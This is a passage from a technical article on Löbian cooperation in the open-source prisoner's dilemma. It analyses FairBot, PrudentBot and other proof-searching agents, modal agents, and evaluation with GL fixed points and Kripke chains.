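The argument's only premise about FairBot is that it cooperates if a proof of cooperation exists. This conditional follows from the code and would hold even if no proof existed, so the argument does not assume that the FairBots cooperate, although it can still look circular. The self-reference it needs is in ψ, which the diagonal lemma constructs explicitly. The proof that FairBot finds is the ten lines above, with FB(FB) in place of φ and every step written out in full.

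One reader of *AI cooperation in practice* made a better objection. If there is a proof that a program returns 1, then it returns 1. That conditional holds for every program, so the reader asked how it could tell us anything about this one. The conditional is indeed true of every program, given that PA is sound, but Löb's theorem requires PA to *prove* it, and PA can't do that for every program. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, the conditional for DefectBot amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. For FairBot, PA can prove the conditional from the code alone.

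Slepnev had posted a solution on LessWrong's wiki under his user name, Cousin it, with the same title as the puzzle. Its program looks for a proof that it returns 1, then 2, then 3, and returns the first number for which it finds a proof. Another reader wondered whether the same method would prove that the program returns 2, since the diagonal lemma provides a suitable ψ for 2 just as it does for 1. That conclusion would also require PA to prove "if there is a proof that the program returns 2, then it returns 2". The code doesn't guarantee this, because the program might find a proof for 1 first and stop.

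### Why the outcome is cooperation

The same check explains why nobody can use Löb's theorem to prove that two FairBots defect. That argument would need PA to prove

□¬FB(FB) → ¬FB(FB),

or "if PA proves that FairBot defects against itself, then it does". Nothing in the code makes FairBot defect when it finds a proof of defection. It looks only for proofs of cooperation, and it would cooperate if it found one, even if PA also proved the opposite. Both proofs could exist only if PA were inconsistent, but PA cannot rule this out.

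FairBot cooperates because a proof of cooperation exists, and defects only when it finds none. Barasz and colleagues describe this as a "positive criterion for action" that breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. By the same theorem, an agent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects would defect against its own copy.

### Two FairBots with different code

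When FairBot meets an exact copy, the same sentence describes both moves. Barasz and colleagues call this "a tidy logical accident" and give a second proof that does not depend on it. Suppose two programmers independently write FairBots, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the sentence "FB₁ cooperates with FB₂" and B the sentence "FB₂ cooperates with FB₁". PA proves the following.

| Line | PA proves | In words |
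|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A) | Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | If there are proofs of both A and B, both programs cooperate. |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each. |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | By lines 2 and 3, if there is a proof that both cooperate, they do. |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

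Line 5 gives each program the proof it needs about the other. The argument requires only that PA can prove line 1, not that the two programs have the same text. PA can prove line 1 for any two programs whose code plainly carries out FairBot's test. A FairBot written in C++ therefore cooperates with one written in Python, a case in which CliqueBot fails. Two FairBots also cooperate if they have different comments or number formulas differently.

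Line 1 also contains only half of FairBot's definition. It requires each program to cooperate if there is a proof that the other does, but doesn't require it to defect otherwise. FairBot therefore cooperates with any opponent that PA can prove meets this condition, even if the opponent also cooperates in cases where FairBot would not.

Slepnev's programs use a slightly different test. Each searches for a proof that the two programs will make the same move, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs search for a proof of the same sentence, so Löb's theorem applies to that sentence directly. PA proves that if there is a proof that their moves match, both cooperate, and so their moves match. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that their moves match, and both programs cooperate.

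A commenter on the 2010 puzzle worried about how this rule would work against a rock that always defects. The rule "cooperate exactly when our moves match" gives no consistent answer. If the program cooperates, the moves differ and it should have defected, but if it defects, they match and it should have cooperated. Requiring a *proof* of a match removes the contradiction. Let σ be the sentence "my move matches the rock's". The program defects exactly when σ has no proof, so σ is equivalent to ¬□σ, which makes it a Gödel sentence. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove σ, so the program defects and σ is true but unprovable in PA.

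Slepnev later tried to describe exactly which programs would cooperate with each other. His draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* defines a set of programs that never cooperate with a program that defects against them. For each program in the set, there must also be a sufficiently short proof that it cooperates whenever there is a proof, up to a given length, that its move matches its opponent's. Any two programs in the set cooperate, even if one uses longer searches or a stronger theory than the other.

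### FairBot is in equilibrium with itself

Two FairBots get 2 each, and they form a program equilibrium because neither player can do better by switching to another program. The only payoff above 2 is 3, which a player gets only by defecting while the other cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can get 3 against it.

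The same argument shows that any unexploitable program that cooperates with its own copy is in equilibrium with that copy. This includes CliqueBot. Replacing one of two CliqueBots always lowers that player's payoff, but replacing one of two FairBots may not, since FairBot cooperates with many other programs. A program that replaces a FairBot and defects gets 1. One that cooperates when PA cannot prove that it does gets the lowest payoff, 0, because FairBot defects. An example is a program that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent.

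*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that two DefectBots are still in equilibrium. A player who expects the other to choose DefectBot therefore gains nothing by choosing FairBot.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, prove the equilibrium result by going through the possible deviations, but they assume only that the proof system is consistent. They wrongly infer from this that it cannot prove a false statement, which does not follow in general. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent produces no contradiction. The resulting system, PA+¬Con(PA), is consistent but unsound.

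Consistency is still enough for ordinary programs that finish running. If such a program returns D, PA can verify the run step by step, so it could prove that the program returns C only if it were inconsistent. Consistency is not enough for the idealised agents of this theory, because their moves can depend on whether a proof of any length exists. For example, an agent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent always defects, assuming PA is in fact consistent. But a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+¬Con(PA) would find a proof that this agent cooperates, and would cooperate with it, getting 0 while the agent gets 3.

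### FairBots with different proof systems

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA) and another that uses PA+1, which adds the axiom Con(PA) to PA.

The argument relies on both systems containing all of PA. The programs are again FB₁ and FB₂, A and B mean the same as before, and □ still means provability in PA. If PA proves A, then FB₂'s system also proves A, so FB₂ finds the proof and cooperates. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □A → B and, in the same way, □B → A. These two statements are line 1 of the earlier table, and the rest of the argument works unchanged inside PA. PA therefore proves A ∧ B, so both larger systems prove it too, and both programs cooperate.

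PA isn't essential here either. For Barasz and colleagues, any shared system works if Löb's theorem holds for it, both larger systems can prove its theorems, and it can prove these facts. Slepnev's wiki solution handled the problem similarly, by replacing "provable" throughout with "provable in both systems".

Two programs that search for proofs in the same system can still fail to cooperate if the system lacks the proofs they need. Suppose a modified FairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA is consistent and PA proves that X cooperates with it. Assuming PA is consistent, the added condition never changes the result of the test. But a proof that the modified program cooperates would also prove that PA is consistent, so PA has no such proof. The original FairBot therefore defects against the modified program. Since PA is sound, it does not prove that the original FairBot cooperates, so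 the modified program defects too.

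## PrudentBot and whether to exploit unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 2, but it could get 3 by defecting because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. CliqueBot does get the 3, but only because it defects against everything except copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues therefore looked for an agent that defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. They found one and called it PrudentBot.

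Such an agent is harder to design than it seems. A common-sense rule is to cooperate if you can prove that your opponent cooperates if and only if you do. An agent following this rule cooperates with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot's move doesn't depend on anyone else's. In logic, "it cooperates if and only if I do" means only that the two moves match, and since CooperateBot always cooperates, they match exactly when the agent cooperates. The agent therefore cooperates if and only if PA proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove that it cooperates.

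When Barasz and colleagues announced their paper on LessWrong in 2013, one reader was troubled that such a basic rule gives the wrong answer. Another replied that the rule needs an account of what the opponent would do if the agent acted differently, and that nobody yet had a good formal theory of this.

### PrudentBot's two tests

PrudentBot keeps FairBot's test and adds one about a different match.

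```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the formula is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The second box expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from PA's consistency, ¬□⊥.

The second test checks whether the opponent's cooperation depends on how others treat it. If the opponent cooperates even with DefectBot, PrudentBot defects, assuming the opponent will cooperate anyway. If the opponent defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot treats its cooperation as conditional and returns it. The test is indirect because it predicts the opponent's response to PrudentBot from its behaviour towards one particular defector.

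PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, since it cooperates only with opponents that pass FairBot's test.

CooperateBot fails the second test. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets a payoff of 3.

FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test. It defects against DefectBot unless PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 proves that PA has no such proof. PA can verify that PA+1 proves FairBot's defection, so only the first test remains. PrudentBot therefore cooperates if PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. Two FairBots with different code are in the same position, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation.

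PrudentBot's copy also passes the second test. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 can prove that PA has no such proof. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with its copy if PA proves that the copy cooperates, which PA does by Löb's theorem.

### Why the second test needs a stronger system

Suppose that both tests used PA. To cooperate with FairBot, the modified PrudentBot would need a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. By FairBot's definition,

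FB(DB) ↔ □DB(FB).

PA proves that DB(FB) is false, so the right-hand side is equivalent to □⊥. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥, which PA can't prove. The same calculation for the modified PrudentBot gives the same result. It would therefore defect against both FairBot and its own copy.

The modified PrudentBot would defect against every agent whose move depends only on what is provable about its opponent. A comment in the LessWrong discussion explains why. If PA were inconsistent, every proof search would succeed, and such an agent would make the same move against all opponents. So if PA could prove that the agent cooperates with one opponent and defects against another, it would prove its own consistency. The modified PrudentBot needs proofs of both kinds of move before it cooperates.

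If both tests used PA+1, PrudentBot would cooperate with FairBot, because PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. But it would still defect against its own copy, because cooperating would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency. For two copies to cooperate, the second test must use a stronger system than the first. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger system, PA+n with a large n, for the second test lets PrudentBot safely cooperate with more opponents. One such opponent is a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. Proving that this version defects against DefectBot takes PA+2, so the standard PrudentBot defects against it, while a PrudentBot that uses PA+2 for the second test cooperates. The stronger PrudentBot is still unexploitable because its first test is unchanged.

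The choice of systems also matters when two PrudentBots meet. A coauthor of the paper worked out the condition for cooperation in reply to a question on LessWrong. The system each program uses for the DefectBot test must prove the consistency of the system the other uses for its first test. A PrudentBot that uses PA+m for the first test and PA+n for the second can be written (m, n). The standard version, (0, 1), doesn't cooperate with (1, 2), because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. But (0, 100) cooperates with both (0, 1) and (99, 1000). The coauthor recommended a version like (0, 100) to anyone submitting a PrudentBot. Another reader suggested using set theory for the second test, which is even stronger but goes beyond what the modal formulas can express.

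### Scores against one another

The table gives the row agent's payoff first. A pair of 2s means both cooperate, a pair of 1s means both defect, and an agent that gets 3 has defected against a cooperator.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
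| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

PrudentBot scores at least as high as each of the others against all four opponents, so it has or ties for the highest average score in any population of these four.

If agents meet at random in a large population of 40% CooperateBots, 20% DefectBots, 20% FairBots and 20% PrudentBots, PrudentBot averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2. FairBot and DefectBot both average 1.8, and CooperateBot averages 1.2. In a population with no CooperateBots, but 40% DefectBots, 30% FairBots and 30% PrudentBots, FairBot and PrudentBot both average 1.6, and DefectBot averages 1.

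PrudentBot's lead over FairBot equals the share of CooperateBots in the population, because it gains one more unit than FairBot against each of them and the same against every other agent. If successful agents multiply and unsuccessful ones die out, the lead may not last, since CooperateBots do worst in the first population and would become rarer. The long-run value of PrudentBot's second test then depends on whether new CooperateBots keep appearing.

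### The cold virus

Barasz and colleagues think the world is full of unconditional cooperators. Their example is a person with a cold who must decide whether to go out. The person would prefer to stay at home to avoid infecting friends. The virus also has a "choice", in a sense, because it could mutate and make the person ill enough to need a hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak. Viruses very rarely do this. On paper the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which the person cooperates by going out and spreading the virus, and the virus cooperates by staying mild. The virus is a CooperateBot because it stays mild whatever the person does, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

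The paper concedes that the example is facetious, but uses it to make the point that agents in the real world aren't clearly labelled. Viruses, companies and governments all show some goal-directed behaviour, and with enough imagination almost any of them can be seen as a CooperateBot in some prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong announcement extends this to anything that can't predict your actions, and warns against an agent that makes "concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on them".

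An obvious objection is that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is a virtue, because it seems wrong to take advantage of an agent that trusts everyone. Barasz and colleagues raise this objection and answer that it comes from thinking of CooperateBot as a person. In their later version of the paper, LaVictoire and colleagues devote a section to the question and conclude that PrudentBot's behaviour is more reasonable for a rational agent than FairBot's.

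They also have an answer for cases where the trusting party really is a person. The payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, so anyone who cares enough about the other side isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player values each unit that the other side receives at a fraction w of one of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 + 2w and exploiting a cooperator is worth 3, so the player prefers to cooperate if w is more than one half. Against a defector, cooperation is worth 3w and defection 1 + w, which gives the same threshold, so above one half cooperation is better whatever the other side does.

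This answers the moral objection within the game, but the programmer still has to tell the cases apart. A rock and a trusting person can both look like CooperateBot to PrudentBot's tests. If the programmer would treat them differently, the payoffs must differ between the two matches, and the program needs some way to recognise which match it is in.

### Third parties that punish exploitation

A more practical objection is that an agent that exploits CooperateBot may lose the cooperation of other agents. Readers on LessWrong described two programs, BabyBear and MamaBear. MamaBear cooperates with an agent if and only if that agent cooperates with BabyBear. If BabyBear is a CooperateBot, PrudentBot defects against it, so MamaBear defects against PrudentBot and both get 1. FairBot cooperates with BabyBear, so MamaBear cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot gets 2.

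PrudentBot thus gains one unit over FairBot for every CooperateBot it meets and loses one for every MamaBear. If these are the only opponents that the two agents treat differently, PrudentBot scores higher exactly when CooperateBots are more common than MamaBears. One reader called the ratio an empirical question.

The pair came up in a discussion of a series of punishers that another reader had proposed. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level copies the move its opponent would make against the level below. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, which defects in return, and the same happens at every higher level. PrudentBot therefore gets 1 against each level above 0, while FairBot gets 2. A different agent could exploit level 0 and cooperate with all the others. It would get 0 against level 1, which would exploit it, and 2 against each higher level.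 If levels 1 to K are equally common, this agent outscores PrudentBot against them when K is at least 3.

One of the paper's authors replied that CooperateBots occur naturally and these punishers do not, so defecting against all CooperateBots was acceptable unless the punishers turned out to be more common. That is reasonable for viruses and rocks, but less so when people write the opponents. The rules of a contest held on LessWrong that year, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample MamaBear that every contestant saw. It cooperates with an opponent if and only if the opponent would cooperate with one particular program that always cooperates. It is easy to exploit, because an agent that cooperates with that program and defects against everything else scores 3 against it.

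There is also a strategic argument for exploiting CooperateBots. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots get 2 in every match, just as FairBots do, so nothing stops them from spreading by chance. If they make up a share c of the population, a DefectBot averages 1 + 2c while a FairBot averages 2, so DefectBots do better and can spread once c exceeds one half. PrudentBots resist this because they defect against CooperateBots, which get 0 from those matches.

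The reader who made this argument thought PrudentBots only delay the problem. A FairBot among PrudentBots scores 2 in every match, as they do, so FairBots can spread by chance and CooperateBots can follow. This reader preferred CliqueBots, which defect against any program whose text differs from their own. But that brings back their original weakness, which is that they can't cooperate with a program that behaves the same way but is written differently.

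### Replacing DefectBot

PrudentBot's second test can look arbitrary because it uses one particular defector to learn about how the opponent behaves toward PrudentBot. Several people have tried to do without the test.

Two agents proposed in the original LessWrong discussion are defined only in terms of the match being played. One defects if it can prove a contradiction, and otherwise cooperates if it can prove that its move will match its opponent's. It cooperates with its own copy and exploits CooperateBot, but it and FairBot defect against each other. To prove that this agent cooperates, PA would have to prove that the search for a contradiction fails, and therefore that PA is consistent.

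The proposer suggested that FairBot was at fault. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, and defecting would be the best move against it. On this view, FairBot defects against an agent because of a sensible choice the agent would make in a case that never arises. A coauthor of the paper found this interesting but still thought that a good decision theory should cooperate with FairBot. To do so and still exploit CooperateBot, a modal agent has to consult a third party. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent doesn't consult a third party, and PA can prove that it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

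A later post, *Yet More Modal Combat*, gives a practical reason to avoid DefectBot. A real opponent that suddenly faced DefectBot might notice that something was wrong and investigate instead of playing the game. The post's agent uses a weak proof system and a strong one. If the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates, the agent defects. Otherwise, it cooperates if the strong system proves that the opponent cooperates. The post claims that the agent cooperates with some FairBots, but commenters pointed out that the agent and an ordinary FairBot defect against each other if the weak system is PA.

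With unlimited proof search, a FairBot that uses a stronger sound system does no better. If it cooperated, it would do so because it had found a proof that the agent cooperates. PA can verify any such proof, so PA would also prove that this FairBot cooperates, and the agent would defect. The stronger system would then have proved something false, which a sound system can't do.

PrudentBot defects unless it can prove that the opponent would punish a defector. SharkBot, a more recent proposal, reverses this burden of proof. It uses a test similar to FairBot's, but defects if it can prove that the opponent cooperates even though there is a proof that SharkBot defects. This is attractive because a program with limited time may fail to understand a cleverer opponent. PrudentBot would then defect and lose a chance to cooperate, whereas SharkBot exploits only opponents that it has proved it can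 exploit.

With unlimited proof search, SharkBot does badly against both FairBot and itself, although its proposer expected it to cooperate with both. SharkBot cooperates only if a certain proof does not exist, and PA can't prove that any given sentence lacks a proof. PA therefore never proves that SharkBot cooperates, so FairBot defects. SharkBot's conditions for cooperating are met, so it cooperates and gets 0. Against a copy of itself, SharkBot's first condition amounts to requiring a PA proof that SharkBot cooperates. No such proof exists, so both defect.

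Another variant cooperates if PA proves both that the opponent cooperates whenever the variant provably cooperates and that the opponent defects whenever the variant provably defects. The table shows what each agent gets when proof search is unlimited, with PA and PA+1 as the two systems in *Yet More Modal Combat*.

| Agent | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
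| PrudentBot | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Contradiction check, then matching moves | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak and strong proof systems | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| SharkBot | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Two hypothetical cases | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last agent fails against its copy because, by Löb's theorem, its two conditions together require PA to prove both that it cooperates and that it defects. Moving the second condition to PA+1, as PrudentBot does, restores cooperation with the copy and with FairBot, but the agent then also cooperates with CooperateBot. CooperateBot never defects, so the second condition can hold only if PA+1 rules out a proof that the agent defects. Once PA proves that the agent cooperates, PA's consistency rules out such a proof, so the condition is met.

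## Modal agents and how to compute their moves

Each match so far has needed its own argument, usually ending with Löb's theorem. For a class of agents that includes FairBot and PrudentBot, a short calculation with "true" and "false" can replace these arguments. Barasz and colleagues call agents in this class *modal agents*, and at the April 2013 workshop they soon began to call a match between two of them "modal combat".

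### The definition

A modal agent's move depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's moves. The exact definition uses formulas built from letters such as p and q, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the ordinary logical connectives and the box (□). A formula is *fully modalized* if every letter in it is inside a box. For example, □p and □(p → q) are fully modalized, but p ∧ □q is not, because its p is outside the box.

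An agent X is a modal agent if there is a fully modalized formula φ and a list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

So φ may refer to the opponent's moves against X itself and against the agents on the list. One agent is simpler than another if it has a lower *rank*. An agent has rank 0 if its list is empty, rank 1 if it lists only agents of rank 0, and so on. In the table, p is the opponent's move against the agent and q is the opponent's move against DefectBot.

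| Agent | Formula | Simpler agents listed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | None | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | None | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | None | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | DefectBot | 1 |

An agent's rank can differ from how deeply the boxes in its formula are nested, but the two are easy to confuse, and *Modal combat*, an introductory article on LessWrong, defines rank both ways. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 has the formula □(¬□⊥ → p), with one box inside another, but its rank is 0 because it consults no other agent.

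The requirement that letters be inside boxes excludes an agent that copies its opponent's move (formula p) and one that does the opposite (formula ¬p). Matches between such agents can have several solutions or none, as in Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's method. The rank requirement prevents circular definitions. If X's formula referred to Y and Y's referred to X, working out either agent's move could require working out the other's, without end.

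### GL and its fixed points

The logic of these formulas is GL. It contains all the laws of ordinary logic and two laws about the box. The first, □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), appeared in the proof of Löb's theorem. The second, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, is Löb's theorem written as a formula. GL also has a rule that if it proves φ, it proves □φ.

If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic and reading the box as "PA proves". Robert Solovay showed the converse, that if GL does not prove a formula, some replacement gives a sentence that PA does not prove. GL therefore proves exactly the laws of provability in PA that the box and the connectives can express.

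Modal agents rely on GL's *fixed-point theorem*. Suppose that every occurrence of p in φ(p) is inside a box. The theorem states that there is a formula ψ without p for which GL proves

ψ ↔ φ(ψ).

Such a ψ is a fixed point of φ. The diagonal lemma also supplies self-referential sentences, but this theorem gives an explicit formula without self-reference. A second theorem states that the fixed point is unique, meaning that if two sentences satisfy the same equation, PA proves they are equivalent. For example, Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, and the fixed point is ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent in PA to the statement that PA is consistent.

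FairBot's match with its copy satisfies p ↔ □p. The constant ⊤ is a fixed point, because GL proves ⊤ ↔ □⊤, so FairBot cooperates. The uniqueness theorem rules out mutual defection as a second solution, although it looked equally consistent with FairBot's definition. For ⊥ to be a fixed point, GL would have to prove ⊥ ↔ □⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥. This formula expresses the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove, so GL cannot prove the formula either.

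When two different agents meet, each move gives one equation. Let a be FairBot's move against PrudentBot and b PrudentBot's move against FairBot. The definitions give

a ↔ □b,

b ↔ □a ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)).

FairBot's move against DefectBot comes from a simpler match and is equivalent to □⊥. The last box therefore contains the tautology ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥, so the box is true and can be dropped. This leaves b ↔ □a, and substituting □a for b in the first equation gives a ↔ □□a. The only fixed point is again ⊤, so both agents cooperate.

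Barasz and colleagues use the same procedure for any two modal agents X and Y. Computing X(Y) may require Y's moves against the agents that X consults, and X's moves against the agents that Y consults. In each of these side matches, at least one agent has a lower rank than in the original match and neither has a higher one. Since ranks are whole numbers, the process ends after finitely many matches. Each match has one equation for each move, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. Because this solution is unique, PA proves that it is equivalent to the agent's actual move. Two modal agents therefore have a definite outcome that depends only on their formulas and those of the agents they consult.

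The fixed-point theorem also allows an agent to refer to its own move, provided that the reference is inside a box, because the reference can always be eliminated. Slepnev's programs, which cooperate if they can prove that their move will match the opponent's, are an example. With unlimited proof search, such a program's own move x satisfies

x ↔ □(x ↔ p).

The fixed point is □p. If PA proves p, it also proves □p, and hence that □p and p are equivalent. Conversely, if PA proves that they are equivalent, it proves □p → p, so by Löb's theorem it proves p. Slepnev's idealised agent therefore has the same formula as FairBot and makes the same move as FairBot against every modal agent.

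### Opponents that behave alike

Two agents are *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every agent Z, PA proves that they make the same move against Z. A modal agent makes the same move against any two behaviourally equivalent opponents, because its move depends on a formula about what the opponent does against it and against certain other agents. Since PA proves that the two opponents make the same moves in all these matches, it also proves that the formula has the same value for both.

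CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent. Suppose someone adds a comment to CliqueBot's code but leaves its stored text unchanged, so that the new program still compares opponents with the original CliqueBot. The new program makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent. But CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against the new program, so it treats two behaviourally equivalent opponents differently.

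A modal agent can move differently against two opponents that make the same moves if PA cannot prove that they do. For example, the agent with the formula ¬□⊥, which cooperates if and only if PA is consistent, makes the same moves as CooperateBot, yet FairBot defects against it.

### The chain of worlds

Guessing ⊤ finds a fixed point for FairBot, but harder matches need a method. The logician Saul Kripke developed a way to evaluate modal formulas in a collection of "worlds", where a formula can be true at some and false at others. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, an online post on a related kind of cooperation, compares this to checking a formula of ordinary logic with a truth table. In general, GL requires a branching tree of worlds. But once the only letters left in the equations are the agents' own moves, the values at a world depend only on its depth, so a single chain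 of worlds 0, 1, 2, … is enough.

The main rule is that □ψ is true at a world if ψ is true at every lower world.

1. At world 0 there are no lower worlds, so every boxed statement is true, even □⊥. Put these values into the agents' formulas to get their moves at world 0.
2. At each later world, mark a boxed statement true if its content was true at all the lower worlds and false otherwise. Use these values to get the agents' moves at that world.
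3. Stop when every boxed statement has the same value as at the world before. From then on, nothing changes, and the lasting values are the agents' actual moves.

The calculation can always continue, because all references to the opponent's moves are inside boxes. The moves at a world therefore depend only on values at lower worlds, which are already known.

The formula □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent, is true only at world 0, and □□⊥, which states that PA+1 is inconsistent, is true only at worlds 0 and 1. In the same way, PA+n's consistency axioms are all true from world n on. If an agent's move is the same at every world from n on, then GL, and therefore PA, proves that those axioms imply this move. The axioms are true if PA is sound, so the lasting value is the agent's actual move. The calculation also shows how strong a system is needed to prove the result, since PA+n proves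 the moves in any match that has settled by world n.

### Three matches worked out

For two FairBots there is one boxed statement, □FB(FB).

| World | □FB(FB) | FB(FB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C |
| 1 | true | C |
| 2 | true | C |

FairBot cooperates at world 0 because every box is true there. At each later world, the box is true because FairBot cooperated at all the earlier ones. It therefore cooperates at every world, so PA proves without any extra axiom that it cooperates, which agrees with the proof from Löb's theorem.

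PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot takes longer to work out. The first test, □CB(PB), is true everywhere because CooperateBot cooperates everywhere. The second test is □(¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB)).

| World | ¬□⊥ | Content of second test, ¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB) | First test | Second test | PB(CB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | true | true | C |
| 1 | true | false | true | true | C |
| 2 | true | false | true | false | D |
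| 3 | true | false | true | false | D |

At world 0, the content of the second test is true only because its "if" part is false. At world 1, PA is consistent and CooperateBot still cooperates with DefectBot, so the content is false. The box is still true at world 1 because it covers only world 0, but it becomes false at world 2, so PrudentBot defects from world 2 on.

PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot at worlds 0 and 1, so someone who stopped as soon as its move repeated would get the wrong answer. The calculation has to continue because the truth value of □⊥ changed between those worlds. The completed table also gives the fixed point, □□⊥. PrudentBot cooperates only at worlds 0 and 1, which are the worlds where □□⊥ is true, so PA proves that PB(CB) is equivalent to □□⊥. PrudentBot would therefore cooperate with CooperateBot only if PA proved its own inconsistency. LaVictoire and colleagues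 note that PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects.

Computing the match between two PrudentBots starts with PrudentBot against DefectBot, because the second test depends on that result. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, where every boxed statement is true. It defects from world 1 on, because DefectBot has defected at a lower world, which makes PrudentBot's first test fail.

| World | PB(DB) | Content of second test, ¬□⊥ → ¬PB(DB) | First test, □PB(PB) | Second test | PB(PB) |
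|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | true | true | C |
| 1 | D | true | true | true | C |
| 2 | D | true | true | true | C |

PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, but this doesn't make the second test fail, because ¬□⊥ is false there. At every other world PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, as the test requires. The second test is therefore always true, which leaves PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB), the same equation as for FairBot.

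A variant, PB′, uses PA instead of PA+1 in the second test. When PB′ plays a copy of itself, this test is □¬PB′(DB), without the condition ¬□⊥.

| World | PB′(DB) | Content of second test, ¬PB′(DB) | First test, □PB′(PB′) | Second test | PB′(PB′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | false | true | true | C |
| 1 | D | true | true | false | D |
| 2 | D | true | false | false | D |

PB′ still cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, and its second test no longer makes an exception for that world. The test is false from world 1 on, because a box at any later world requires its formula to hold at world 0 too. The two copies therefore defect against each other.

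### Stronger systems ignore more worlds

A test that uses PA+n disregards all worlds below n, so a test that uses PA+1 disregards world 0. This makes it easy to check the earlier claim that PrudentBots built on different systems can fail to cooperate. Let P be the standard PrudentBot, which uses PA for its first test and PA+1 for its second. Let Q be a PrudentBot that uses PA+1 and PA+2 instead.

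| World | P(DB) | Q(DB) | P(Q) | Q(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | D | D | C |
| 3 | D | D | D | D |

Q's first test excludes world 0, so DefectBot's defection does not affect Q's move until world 2, and Q still cooperates with DefectBot at world 1. P's second test includes world 1, so P defects against Q from world 2 on. This makes Q defect too at world 3. If P used PA+2 for its second test, the test would also exclude world 1, and P and Q would both cooperate.

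The chain also shows that PA+2 cannot always settle PrudentBot's move, although one coauthor claimed that it could in the LessWrong discussion of Barasz and colleagues. PA+2 does settle it in PrudentBot's matches with CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and itself. But consider an agent W with the formula □p ∧ □□⊥, a FairBot that also requires PA to prove its own inconsistency. W always defects, because PA does not prove this. At worlds 0 and 1, however, □□⊥ is true and W cooperates with PrudentBot. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with W at worlds 0, 1 and 2 and defects from world 3 on, so PA+2 cannot prove either move. Adding more boxes to □□⊥ delays PrudentBot's switch to defection by as many worlds as one likes. LaVictoire and colleagues make a safer claim, that for any pair of agents defined in their paper, some PA+n settles both moves.

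### Why an agent like PrudentBot must consult another agent

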